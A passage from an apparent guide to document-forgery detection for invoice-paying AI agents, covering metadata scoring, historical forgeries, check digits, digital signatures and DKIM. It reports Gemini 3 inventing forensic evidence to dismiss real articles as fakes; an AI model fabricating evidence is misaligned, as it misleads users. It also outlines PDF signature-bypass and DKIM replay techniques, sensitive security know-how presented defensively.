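In one test, the forger changed the date on a certificate and exported the file from an editing program. The platform's genuine certificates came from a program called pypdf, never had a modification date, and used at most three fonts from the Courier and Helvetica families. The forged file named the design tool Canva as its producer, had a modification date and contained a fourth font, DejaVu Sans. The name of a known editor gave the metadata module a score of 85, and the foreign font gave the fonts module 65. The other modules scored 0. Metadata has a weight of 0.35 and fonts 0.30, and the weights of all seven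 modules add up to 1.30:

weighted mean = (0.35 × 85 + 0.30 × 65) / 1.30 = 37.9

0.9 × highest module score = 0.9 × 85 = 76.5

S = max(37.9, 76.5) = 76.5

The forgery would have passed on the weighted mean alone, because the modules that found nothing dilute the scores of the two that did. The second term prevents this. The first term is meant to reward agreement between modules, but it never decided a result in the tests, and the weights make that almost inevitable. The five modules that look for forgery have a combined weight of only 1.00. (The other two check that the file is readable and contains no malicious code.) Even if all five gave the same score, the weighted mean would be 77% of that score, which is less than 90%.

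In practice, S is 0.9 times the worst anomaly. A certificate with a foreign font, an extra revision and no QR code scores 63, the same as one that only lacks the QR code. By Bayes' rule, independent anomalies should each multiply the odds of forgery, so using only the worst one discards evidence. El Jakani and colleagues suggest improving the score with a probabilistic combination calibrated on documents that reviewers have already judged.

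### With and without the references

The researchers tested two issuers, with 30 genuine certificates from each, and forged every certificate in six ways:

| Change to the certificate | Flagged | Score (issuer A / issuer B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 | 0 / 0 |
| New date in a foreign font, saved incrementally | 60 of 60 | 63 / 63 |
| New date, exported from an editing program | 60 of 60 | 76.5 / 63 |
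| New date in a foreign font, original metadata restored | 60 of 60 | 58.5 / 58.5 |
| QR code removed, original metadata restored | 60 of 60 | 63 / 63 |
| QR code replaced, original metadata restored | 60 of 60 | 54 / 54 |
| New date in the page's own font, original metadata restored | 0 of 60 | 0 / 0 |

TrustPaper flagged all 300 of the simpler forgeries and none of the genuine files. It rated only 30 of the forgeries as falsification and referred most of the 300 for human review.

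When the same modules ran without the references, using general rules such as "any incremental save is suspicious", every file scored 49.5, whether genuine or forged, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Issuer A's software leaves unused objects in its files, and issuer B converts its certificates from web pages and then adds a signing revision. The general rules flag all of this as suspicious. With the references, the program accepts two revisions from issuer B and flags only a third.

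This is good evidence for the principle behind diplomatics, but the test was smaller than it looks from the number of files. Because real certificates contain health data, the researchers generated files from two synthetic issuers, imitating patterns they had seen on real platforms. The rules are deterministic, and every file from the same issuer with the same change got the same result, so the 300 forgeries amount to ten distinct cases and the 60 genuine files to two. Even 60 independent genuine files without a false alarm would be compatible with a false alarm rate of about 5%. A real supplier, with several clerks and occasional software updates, is also less regular than a script. El Jakani and colleagues say that the test does not estimate real-world rates.

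The forgery that TrustPaper missed is worrying for an agent that pays bills. The forger wrote the new date in a font that the page already used, saved the whole file afresh and restored the metadata. Changing an account number this way may be easier than it sounds, because a typical invoice contains so many numbers that its font probably includes all ten digits. The fingerprint isn't much of a secret either, since every customer of the supplier has genuine invoices to study, and so does a criminal who has been reading the supplier's email.

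The test also treated each certificate's claimed issuer as known. In normal use, the program may have to infer the issuer from the text and metadata, which the forger controls. An agent can avoid this by choosing the reference set for the supplier named on the company's own purchase order. The median analysis took only about two-thirds of a second.

### When there is nothing to compare, or the wrong thing

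A new supplier has no past invoices, so the agent can compare its invoice only with a general idea of what invoices look like. TrustPaper's performance without references suggests that this comparison may be of little use. The agent can also ask the supplier for a specimen invoice, through a contact it found independently.

A small reference set causes false alarms. If a measurement varies freely and nothing at the supplier has changed, the chance that the next genuine invoice exceeds the highest of *n* references is 1/(n + 1), which is about 17% with five references and 5% with twenty. Features that rarely vary, such as the number of fonts, cause fewer false alarms. Historians often have few references. For example, bsavill counts seventeen authentic royal charters to Saint-Denis that survive from before 700.

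When a supplier changes its software, every reference can go out of date at once. If issuer A moved to a program that writes modification dates, each genuine certificate would break a rule with an impact of 80 and score at least 72, which means "falsification", until somebody approved a new fingerprint. The agent should not approve one by itself, because the first forgery from a new source looks the same as the first invoice from a new program. Later invoices can help distinguish them, since a real upgrade affects all of them, but an agent that has to pay today needs to ask the supplier.

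Forgers can also start from a genuine document, so that the forgery keeps some of its features. In 1061, a dispute broke out between the monks of Saint-Denis and the bishop of Paris over his control of the monastery. Robert Berkhofer's *Forgeries and Histories at Saint-Denis* recounts how the monks took a dossier of charter copies to a papal synod in Rome in 1065. The monks also produced false originals. Daily Medieval (2025), a history blog, quotes Berkhofer's explanation that they wrote many of these on the back of genuine papyri from the time of the early Frankish kings. An examiner who tested only the papyrus would find it the right age.

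A forger who reuses part of a genuine document still has to join it to something new, and the join may show. In 1198 a man presented the cathedral chapter of Milan with an order from Innocent III to admit him as a canon. The pope doubted the style and script but found the lead seal genuine. Closer inspection showed that the seal was slightly swollen where the cord entered it, and one end of the cord came out with a gentle pull. The forger had cut the cord of a real seal and worked it back into the lead. An agent checking an invoice can look for a similar join by searching past invoices for one that a forger might have edited. If the new invoice has the same permanent file identifier as an old one, it probably derives from it, though the reason can be innocent.

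Comparing a document with its issuer's habits is almost useless against an insider. An official with access to the real clerks, formulas and seal can produce a false document that matches the references in every respect. According to New Advent, an online Catholic encyclopedia, two officials of the papal administration, Domenico of Viterbo and Francesco Maldente, were executed in 1489. Their forgeries included a bull that allowed priests in Norway to celebrate Mass without wine. A criminal who logs in to a supplier's accounting software can do the same by changing the bank details and sending an invoice.

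### Forgeries in the reference set

The comparison also assumes that the reference documents are genuine. Mabillon based his rules on the main charters of the early Frankish kings, which he had declared beyond doubt. In the early eighteenth century, the Jesuit Barthélemy Germon argued that those charters were suspect. If he had been right, Mabillon's rules would have lost their basis.

The Hitler diaries show how a comparison can fail when the reference documents are also forged. In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Hitler's diaries, sixty volumes it had bought for 9.3 million marks. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had written them all. He had shown the first volume to a collector, Fritz Stiefel, who compared it with the other Hitler manuscripts in his collection. According to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023), the diary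 was judged genuine as a result of this comparison. But Kujau had been supplying Stiefel with forged Hitler manuscripts for years.

*Stern* then made the same mistake with professionals. According to Harris's *Selling Hitler*, two of its staff visited Ordway Hilton in April 1982. Hilton was a retired document examiner who had worked for the New York police for almost thirty years. They gave him two doubtful documents, one of them a page cut from a diary volume, without telling him that any diaries existed. They also gave him seven samples of what they said was Hitler's writing. Three were photocopies of genuine documents in the German Federal Archives. The other four were a note promoting a general and three signed photographs, all forged by Kujau. These were originals rather than photocopies, and came from the collection of Gerd Heidemann, the *Stern* reporter who was buying the diaries.

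Hilton noticed that the cross-stroke of the "A" in "Adolf" slanted downward in the photocopies but was horizontal in the originals. He let the difference pass because the originals bore dates at least four years later and signatures do change. He concluded that Hitler had written both documents. He described one signature as typical of 1940, but the examples he cited for comparison were the photographs and the promotion note, which Kujau had also forged. Max Frei-Sulzer, a retired Swiss police scientist, also received forged samples and reached the same conclusion after two months of work. Harris found that *Stern*'s staff had failed to keep the archive's samples apart from Heidemann's, and he found no plot to mislead the two experts.

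Contaminated samples explain only part of the failure at most. A handwriting expert from the German police had five genuine samples from the Federal Archives and no forged ones, and still declared three of *Stern*'s documents genuine "with a probability bordering on certainty". Harris blames haste and the small amount of writing available. Charles Hamilton, a New York autograph dealer who knew Hitler's handwriting well, did better with only photocopies of a few excerpts. In *Time*'s "Hitler's Forged Diaries", he says that Hitler's lines always sloped downward at the end of a sentence, and the diary's did not. He also found the writing too consistent. Genuine documents vary, so an examiner needs enough of them to know how much variation is normal.

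Other checks quickly exposed the diaries once *Stern* handed over whole volumes. Josef Henke, the archivist who led the historical examination, describes them in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*. Two federal laboratories found that the paper, ink and binding were not from the 1930s or early 1940s. Henke and a colleague found that Kujau had copied entries from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, sometimes without understanding them. In one entry, Hitler, aged 48, receives congratulations on fifty years in the army. Henke considered the handwriting, which *Stern* had relied on, close to a masterpiece, but he thought the rest was easy to expose.

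An agent can contaminate its own reference set by adding every invoice it pays, because a forgery that passes once becomes a model for the next. TrustPaper's rules would be especially vulnerable, since a single reference is enough to make a value normal. If the forged certificate exported from Canva had been included among issuer A's genuine references, it would score 0 instead of 76.5. Canva would be an allowed producer, DejaVu Sans an allowed font and four an acceptable number of fonts, and a modification date would no longer be unprecedented.

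The agent should therefore add an invoice to its references only after independent evidence that it was genuine. One good sign is that the supplier has acknowledged the payment through a contact the company already knew, since a supplier whose money went to a criminal would still be asking for it. The agent should also record where each reference came from and compare each one with the rest, which will usually reveal a single forgery. This might not have revealed four forgeries among seven samples, but sorting those samples by source would have, because the slanting strokes were all in the copies from the archive and the horizontal ones were all in Heidemann's originals.

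## Testing the contents for anachronism and contradiction

A forger who copies a supplier's layout perfectly must still fill in dates, names, sums and reference numbers, and any of these can conflict with something the agent knows. An anachronism is a detail that doesn't fit the document's stated date, such as a tax rate that took effect a month later. A contradiction is a pair of statements that can't both be true, such as a total that differs from the sum of its line items. Many of these errors remain when the text is copied, so an agent can look for them even if it has only the extracted text.

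### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The most famous case is the Donation of Constantine, a supposed decree in which the Roman emperor, newly baptised and cured of leprosy, gave Pope Sylvester I control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery, while working for a king who was disputing territory with the pope. For his treatise, translated as *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922), Valla used a copy of the text in a collection of church law, so he had no ink or seal to examine.

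The decree names Constantine's "satraps" ahead of the Senate among those who approved the gift. A satrap was a provincial governor in the Persian empire, and Valla had never read of one at Rome. The emperor's clerks wrote official titles every day and were unlikely to get them wrong, but a forger centuries later had to guess. The word is also a clue to when the forger lived, because people at Rome began calling high officials satraps in the mid-eighth century.

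Another of Valla's arguments needs almost no outside knowledge, because the decree contradicts itself. It was supposedly issued within days of the baptism, and it places the pope above four other great bishoprics, including Constantinople. Further down, the emperor announces a plan to build a city in his own name at Byzantium. That city is Constantinople, so the decree ranks the bishopric of a city that, according to the same text, had not yet been built.

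Valla also asked what else would exist if the gift had been real. A pope who ruled the West would have issued coins. Valla owned coins with Latin inscriptions that Constantine had issued after becoming a Christian, but nobody had reported a papal one. The strength of an argument from missing evidence depends on how likely the evidence was to survive, and rulers' coins usually survive in large numbers.

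Some of the arguments in Valla's treatise don't hold up. Roger Pearse, who says he is not a scholar, reviews them one by one in the Tertullian Project's *The Donation of Constantine*. He finds the core sound but points out that a copyist could have introduced some of the wrong words. To show that Constantine's gifts went to an earlier pope, Valla quoted a letter that was itself forged. An agent can make the same mistake if it checks an invoice against a web page that the fraudster wrote.

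### The Niger uranium letters

In October 2002, as the United States moved towards war with Iraq, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that appeared to show that Niger had agreed in 2000 to sell uranium to Iraq. The CIA had already circulated three reports of such a deal from a foreign intelligence service, one of which included the purported verbatim text of the agreement for 500 tons.

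The papers were full of mistakes. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential commission's 2005 report, lists flawed letterheads, forged signatures, misspellings, odd stamps and wrong titles for officials and government bodies. The agreement cited an out-of-date law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. CNN (2003) reported that one letter, dated October 2000, was on the paper of a military government from the 1980s. It carried the signature of a man who, according to CNN's sources, had not been foreign minister for 14 years.

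Some of these mistakes are stronger evidence of forgery than others. Honest clerks mistype weekdays, and a poor ministry might use up old stationery. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for a letter dated 2000 to have the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, received the papers on 4 February 2003. *Case Study* says it concluded "immediately" that they were forgeries. It notified the United States on 3 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. In those 27 days, the agency compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government, according to Voice of America's report of what IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei told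 the UN Security Council. It also interviewed Iraqi officials. A CIA memo of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), did not dispute the finding.

The US government had held the papers for almost four months by the time the IAEA received them. The State Department's intelligence analysts doubted them in October, but the CIA did not examine them. A chronology that the CIA prepared for Congress, attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, explains why. CIA staff who saw the papers in Rome kept no copies because the embassy was sending them to the State Department. The State Department offered the CIA copies at a meeting, but the CIA never received them and did not press for them. In January 2003, after the State Department's analysts had warned that the papers were forgeries, a CIA officer discovered that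 the agency didn't have them. On 28 January President Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

*Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee later faulted the CIA for this delay. Checking a weekday takes seconds, but someone has to have the document and decide to check it. Like the CIA, an agent that receives only a colleague's summary of an invoice can't check the document itself.

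The CIA finally received translations on 7 February. According to its chronology, the errors in format and grammar were "key forensic clues" that "were not conveyed in the translation process". Translators tend to produce correct sentences even when the original is clumsy, and a plain translation leaves out the letterhead. The wrong weekday and the former minister's name would still appear in the translation. Language models also translate into smooth prose, so an agent that handles foreign invoices should check the original text before translating it.

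The French assessment that had seemed to support the story rested on the same papers, so it added no independent evidence. In November 2002 a French official had told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. According to an IAEA official quoted in the chronology, the French seemed "embarrassed" after looking at the papers again.

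### Checks an agent can run

The same methods work on ordinary business documents:

| Check | What the agent compares | What it needs | How a genuine document can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Weekday with date; invoice date with order, delivery and payment dates | A calendar and the order records | Somebody mistyped a date |
| Office holders | The signatory's name and title with whoever held the post that day | A staff list or register that covers the date | The register is out of date |
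| Arithmetic | Quantities, prices, discounts and tax with the total | Code to do the sums | The supplier rounds each line separately |
| Identifiers within a file | Every appearance of an account, tax or order number | The text of all the pages | One page hides some of the digits |
| Identifiers across files | The same numbers with those on contracts and earlier invoices | Past documents | The supplier changed banks |
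| Check digits | A number with its own built-in test | The formula | The agent misread a scan |

A language model is useful for finding these items, but ordinary code should compare them, because it won't skip an account number in a long list or get a different total when it adds the same column twice. The agent should record which two statements conflicted and where it found each one, so that a human can check whether the error is in the invoice or in the company's own records.

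### What a valid account number proves

Check digits are extra digits calculated from the rest of a number. An International Bank Account Number (IBAN) starts with a country code and two check digits, followed by the details of the bank and account. A standard British example is GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. The test has three steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end: WEST12345698765432GB82.
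2. Replace each letter with a number, where A is 10, B is 11 and so on up to Z, which is 35: 3214282912345698765432161182.
3. Divide by 97. The IBAN is valid only if the remainder is 1.

The division can proceed in pieces, putting each remainder in front of the next group of digits:

321428291 ÷ 97 leaves 70

702345698 ÷ 97 leaves 29

297654321 ÷ 97 leaves 24

2461182 ÷ 97 leaves 1

The number passes. If the agent misreads the last digit as a 3, the remainder is 28 and the number fails. The test catches every error in a single digit, every swap of two neighbouring digits, and about 96 out of 97 random changes. It therefore protects well against the agent misreading a scan, which would send the money to the wrong account or nowhere.

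The check-digit test is almost useless against fraud. A criminal who redirects a payment needs an account that can receive it, and the bank has already given that account a valid IBAN. If the criminal holds account 11223344 at the same branch as in the example, the IBAN is GB16 WEST 1234 5611 2233 44, which also leaves a remainder of 1. Nearly all invoices pass the test, whether genuine or redirected, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The test shows only that the number is well formed, not who owns the account.

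### Benford's law

Auditors have a test for invented figures as well. In many collections of financial figures, the first digit is more often small than large. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit *d*:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the figures should begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. This pattern tends to appear when amounts range from tens to many thousands. People who make up figures often spread the first digits too evenly.

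The test needs many figures because small samples vary a lot. Among 20 genuine amounts, about 6 should begin with 1, but anything from 2 to 10 would be normal. A forger who used all nine first digits equally often would produce about 2, so the forgery could pass. Among 1,000 genuine amounts, the normal range is roughly 272 to 330, and the same forger would produce only about 111. The test may therefore be worth running on a year of expense claims, but not on a single invoice.

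Some genuine figures also depart from Benford's law. A supplier that sells one product for £95 will have many amounts that begin with 9. Invoice numbers follow a sequence, and companies may set their prices just below a round number. A Benford test would not detect the typical redirected invoice anyway, because the criminal leaves the supplier's real amounts unchanged.

### What three loan reviewers noticed

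Checking identifiers produced the only successes in a small test of human reviewers published in October 2026. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* describes the test, which started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar PDFs, all belonging to one person. AI coding agents made 134 forgeries from these files by replacing that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious loan applicants. The agents left every amount, date and balance unchanged and kept each issuer's fonts and layout.

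The researchers hired three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors and gave each of them one applicant's files. The reviewers were to look for problems, including doubts about authenticity, but did not know that anyone had altered the files. They returned 132 judgements, marking 115 files as clear, 15 as suspicious and 2 as lacking enough information.

Only 14 judgements (10.6%) gave a reason that traced back to the forgery, and in all 14 the reason was a mismatch between identifiers. Editing had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. Nine judgements cited account numbers that differed within one file, three cited taxpayer numbers that differed between forms, and two cited letters about an account that no longer matched its statement.

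| Mismatch present in the forged file | Judgements | Traced to the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only with other files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

No reviewer caught a forgery by its appearance. In seven judgements, reviewers mentioned visual faults such as inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands. Those seven count as successes only because the reviewers had also noticed the account numbers. Reviewers suspected three other files for reasons unrelated to the editing, including one that correctly showed a brokerage account as empty.

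Reviewers' low detection rate for mismatches across files suggests an advantage for agents. To find a mismatch, a reviewer had to remember a number while reading more than 40 documents for a fee of $25 or $30. A program can extract every number and compare all the pairs. The researchers' own comparison found mismatches in 101 of the 132 files, but they had the genuine originals to help them. A lender's agent would not have the originals, and it would have to allow for applicants who have several accounts or have recently moved.

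The percentages mean little outside this test. The 132 judgements are far from independent because they came from three reviewers, who each saw one applicant's files, and many numbers were repeated. One reviewer reported labelling errors and changed 18 judgements from suspicious to clear. The files without mismatches were mostly credit-card statements, so the type of document may explain part of the difference between the rows. The researchers work for Scam.ai, the forgery-detection company behind several of the image tests described earlier. Most importantly, the test contained no genuine files, so it can't show how often these reviewers would have raised similar concerns about honest applicants. Without that false alarm rate, readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

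### Rules written by a language model

Someone has to write the comparison code, and a company may need different rules for each kind of document. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models could write these rules. The study used data from a German state police office and a system that checks scans of passports, driving licences and other printed documents. Software engineers had written the system's rules by hand. One rule checks whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country. The most complicated rule fits a straight line to documents of the same type to check whether document numbers rise with the date of issue.

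That last rule would work well for invoices. If a supplier's May invoice was number 5,210 and its July invoice was number 5,290, an invoice dated June and numbered 4,100 needs an explanation.

The researchers trained two small open models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the system's code, existing rules and records of document properties. They then described new rules in plain language and compared the models' results with code that experts had written or corrected. The models never produced a matching result without the training, but with it their best success rates were 26% on the easier tasks and 30% on the harder ones. The researchers chose small models so that sensitive data could stay on one local machine, and today's leading models write much better code. The test also used artificial changes to document records, so it did not measure how many real forgeries the rules would catch.

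The models' most common mistake, which is still worth guarding against, was to write the test itself correctly but make errors in the lines that determine which documents it applies to. The researchers give the example of a rule that German driving licences issued between March 2000 and March 2010 must be plastic. If the code omits the dates, it flags genuine older paper licences. When the researchers repaired these lines automatically, the best success rates rose to 44% and 50%.

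If a model writes a rule in code once, instead of judging each document afresh, an expert can read the code, run it on a few hundred old invoices and count the false alarms before the agent relies on it. The rule then treats every invoice the same way.

### When the forger makes no mistakes

All these checks work only if the forger makes a mistake. In the loan study, the editing software could easily have avoided the mismatched identifiers by replacing each number consistently across the package. The researchers did not test such a package, and the reviewers might have found other clues in it.

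Forgers can also run these checks. Whoever wrote the Niger letters apparently didn't check the dates against a calendar, but a forger today can ask an AI agent to verify the weekdays, recalculate the tax and look up the current finance director. A clean result will then be weaker evidence of authenticity than it was when forgers worked by hand. A clear contradiction is still worth investigating, but fewer forgeries will contain one.

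The invoice with the new bank account contains one mismatch, an account number that differs from the one on earlier invoices, and the agent should always find it. But a genuine change of bank produces the same mismatch. Further reading of the invoice cannot show whether the change is genuine, because a criminal can write the line about changing banks as easily as the supplier can.

### When a true document looks impossible

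An agent can also mistake a genuine document for a forgery because its own knowledge is out of date. A language model learns most of its facts from training data that stops at a certain date. If a company merges, a government changes a tax rate, or a new minister takes office after that date, the model may flag a genuine document that mentions the change as anachronistic. Even a simple rule that no document may carry a future date fails if the agent is wrong about today's date.

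The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described such a case in November 2025, after getting early access to Google's Gemini 3. The model denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it recent articles and images, it called them fakes made with generative AI, citing supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries and tiny details in image-search thumbnails. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool, and it accepted the date once it could search the web. Until then, it had started from the assumption that the documents were impossible and invented forensic evidence to support it.

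Many histories and inscriptions from Constantine's time survived to show which titles Romans used, so Valla could argue that Constantine had no satraps. A model has no such record of the months after its training. If a supplier's new name is unfamiliar to it, that may only mean that the name is new. The agent should therefore treat such a detail as unknown until it finds a source that covers the date in question and contradicts it. For a company's name or directors, it should check the official register. The software running the agent should supply today's date.

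Outdated knowledge can also make a forgery look right. Suppose a supplier's finance director left last month and a criminal signs a letter in that person's name. A model that knows only the former director will find that the name and title match. An agent whose list of ministers was as old as the forger's would likewise have missed the error in the Niger minister's signature. Rules written as code also become outdated. Schmidberger and colleagues note that their models need retraining when new information about forgeries arrives, and suggest giving the models access to an up-to-date database instead.

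## Digital signatures and signed records of origin

A criminal can copy everything visible on a supplier's invoice and check the copy for mistakes before sending it. A digital signature is harder to imitate because making one requires a secret number that never appears in the document. A picture of a handwritten signature is not a digital signature, and neither is a printed box with the words "Digitally signed by". Anyone can paste either onto a page, so an agent can't verify a digital signature by looking at the page.

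### How a signature works

Signing and checking an invoice takes six steps:

1. The supplier's software creates two linked numbers. The supplier keeps one secret (the private key) and gives the other to anyone who wants it (the public key).
2. The software runs the invoice through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash.
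3. The software combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the invoice.
4. The agent hashes the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.
5. The agent checks the certificate, a record in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the supplier. The authority signs the certificate, and the agent needs a list of authorities it trusts.
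6. The agent asks whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because somebody stole the private key.

A toy version of RSA, a common signing method, shows why step 4 works. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The hash is the remainder after dividing the account number by 33.

hash of account 98765432 = 29

signature = remainder of 29⁷ ÷ 33 = 17

check = remainder of 17³ ÷ 33 = 29

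The check returns the hash, so the signature is valid. If a criminal changes the account to 11223344, the hash becomes 11 but the check still gives 29, so the signature fails. Signing the new number requires the private key. Here anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but a typical real key uses a number of about 617 digits, too long to factor by any publicly known method on today's computers. Real hash functions also have far more than 33 possible values, so a forger can't find another invoice with the same hash by searching.

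### The seal and its matrix

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the right person used the key or that the contents are true. It also doesn't reliably show the time of signing unless an independent service has added a signed timestamp.

Medieval seals had much the same strengths and limits as digital signatures. An official pressed an engraved metal die, called a matrix, into wax or lead. Outsiders found a good seal hard to imitate, but whoever held the matrix could seal anything. A real seal could also be moved to a false document, as it was by the man who brought a false papal order to Milan in 1198. A digital signature moved to another invoice fails because it doesn't match that invoice's hash. But the theft of a private key is harder to notice than the theft of a matrix, because a thief can copy the key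 and leave the original in place.

A criminal may not need to steal the key. If the supplier's accounting software signs every invoice automatically, anyone who can log in and change the bank details will get a valid signature on the altered invoice.

An agent may meet signatures in four forms:

| Form | Who usually signs | What the agent can run | What a valid result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PDF | The supplier or its invoicing software | `pdfsig` or the pyHanko library | Nobody has changed the signed version of the file |
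| DKIM on email | The sending domain's mail server | A DKIM library, on the raw message | Nobody has changed the signed parts since that server handled them |
| Content Credentials on images | A camera, editing program or image generator | `c2patool` | Nobody has changed the image or its record since signing |
| Verifiable credential | A body such as a university or bank | A credential verification library | The issuer's key signed these statements |

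### Signed PDFs

Software signs a PDF with an incremental save, which adds an object containing a field called `ByteRange`. This field defines which bytes the hash covers. In an invented example where the field reads [0 30000 46384 3616], the hash covers the first 30,000 bytes of the file and another 3,616 bytes starting at position 46,384. The gap between them holds the signature, which can't be part of its own hash. The signed part ends at byte 50,000 (46,384 + 3,616), so if the file is 52,100 bytes long, somebody appended 2,100 bytes after the signing. The addition may be innocent, such as a second person's signature on a contract.

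*1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues, 2019) describes three results that PDF viewers can display: the signature is valid and the key trusted, the key is untrusted, or the signature is invalid. A signature made with an untrusted key deserves no more weight than a missing one, since a forger can create a key and certificate in a supplier's name within minutes. An agent can be stricter than the viewers' default and accept only the certificate that the supplier used on earlier invoices. This also stops a criminal with a genuine certificate for a similarly named company.

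A failed signature check does not prove forgery. *Document Security & Authenticity*, a talk for the PDF Association (Parikh, Bochilo and Gaponenko, 2025), presented support cases in which validation failed even though the software followed the specification. In one, viewers rejected a timestamp added to a signature in an incremental update. The agent should find out what changed and ask for a fresh copy.

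### Changing the page under a valid signature

Mladenov and colleagues, a team at Ruhr University Bochum and the security firm Hackmanit, also showed that a forger could change the displayed content of a signed PDF without the viewer noticing. The forger needed only one signed file, such as an Amazon invoice, and no private key. They developed three kinds of attack:

- Remove information that the viewer needs to check the signature. Some viewers treated the missing information as no problem and reported the signature as valid.
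- Append new content in an incremental save, malformed so that the viewer doesn't recognise it as a change.
- Move the signed content elsewhere in the file, adjust `ByteRange` so that the hash still covers it, and put new content in its old place.

Of the 22 desktop viewers tested, 21 were vulnerable to at least one attack, including Adobe Reader, as were six of eight online validation services. The PDF Association replied that the first two kinds of attack fail against software that closely follows PAdES, the technical standard behind signatures under EU law. The viewers' makers fixed the flaws, but the Bochum researchers then found others.

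*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) describes an attack in which the attacker prepares the document before anybody signs it. A contract might contain a second, hidden version of the payment terms. The signer sees and signs the harmless version, and the attacker then appends a small, correctly formed update that makes the hidden one visible. This worked on 16 of 29 viewers. Another ten gave the same warning for the attack as for a legitimate change, so a user could not tell the two apart. By 7 December 2020, 15 of these 26 viewers had fixes. Adobe's fix compares the document with and without the later update. The attack threatens contracts more than ordinary invoices, because an outsider rarely gets to edit an invoice before the supplier signs it.

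A third study, *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021), examined certified PDFs, whose first signer can permit certain later changes, such as filling in a form or adding comments. In its example, an attacker changes a $100 payment to "Honest Corp." into a $100,000 payment to "Evil Corp." at a different account. Attacks using comments that looked like ordinary page text succeeded in 15 of the 26 PDF viewing programs tested, and only two programs resisted every attack the team tried. Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released patches in late 2020 or early 2021.

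Similar flaws have appeared since. In December 2025, the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency, listed two signature-checking flaws. *CVE-2025-64787* describes one in Adobe's Acrobat Reader, and *CVE-2025-55311* describes one in Foxit's software that let a PDF hide changes made after signing. A third NIST entry, *CVE-2025-59803*, describes scripts that changed other pages of a document while the signer was applying the signature. Newer versions fix all three flaws, so updates matter, but an agent should not rely entirely on a viewer's signature check.

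An agent has an additional problem if one tool validates the signature and another extracts the text. As Mainka and colleagues point out, online services report whether a signature is valid but not what a reader would see. The validator may approve the signed version while the language model reads an account number from a later update. The agent can prevent this in four steps:

1. Check that `ByteRange` starts at byte 0 and leaves out only the signature, and treat any missing information as a failure.
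2. Copy the file up to the end of the signed part.
3. Read the account number from that copy, both as text and as a page image, because an image can cover up text underneath.
4. Compare the copy with the current version and send any difference in payment details to a human.

This makes the agent read the version that the supplier signed. It would not help if a script changed the document during signing, because the signature would then cover the altered content.

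### Email signatures

Even when a PDF is unsigned, the email that delivered it may be signed. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a domain such as supplier.com sign the messages its servers send. The receiving server looks up the public key in the domain's DNS records, so DKIM needs no certificate authority.

A DKIM signature covers the message body, including any attachments, and a selection of header fields that must include "From". A valid result shows that the hashed content is unchanged since the domain signed it (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, 2011). An attached invoice is therefore the file that the signing server handled, but the server did not check whether the invoice's account number was right.

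Agents can misread a valid result in several ways:

- The signing domain doesn't have to match the sender's address. The agent should compare both with the domain it already has on file, because a criminal can register a similar name and sign perfectly valid emails from it.
- A setting called `l=` limits how much of the body the hash covers, and anyone can add text after that point. With `l=0`, a forger can replace the whole body.
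- The receiving server often writes its verdict into the email's header, and a forger can write a false one there in advance. The agent should accept only a verdict from its own company's server.

Crocker and colleagues advise treating a message with an invalid signature like one with no signature. A signature can become invalid without forgery, for instance when a mailing list adds a line on how to unsubscribe. Domains also withdraw old keys, so a genuine email may fail the check if the agent first runs it months later.

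DKIM does not protect against a hijacked mailbox. When a criminal logs in to a supplier's account and sends an invoice with new bank details, the supplier's server signs it like any other message. The signature check then passes, because the domain matches and the attachment is unaltered.

Some criminals get a valid signature without breaking into anything. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2025) describes scammers who opened PayPal merchant accounts and paused a subscription, which made PayPal send a notification from its real address. Others, according to KnowBe4's *Warning* (2026), put instructions and a telephone number in the seller's name or a custom note on a PayPal invoice, then send the invoice to an address of their own. PayPal signs the email, and the scammers forward it unchanged to their victims. The signature stays valid because the "To" field still contains the scammers' address, as Kaseya's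 *DKIM replay attacks exposed* notes.

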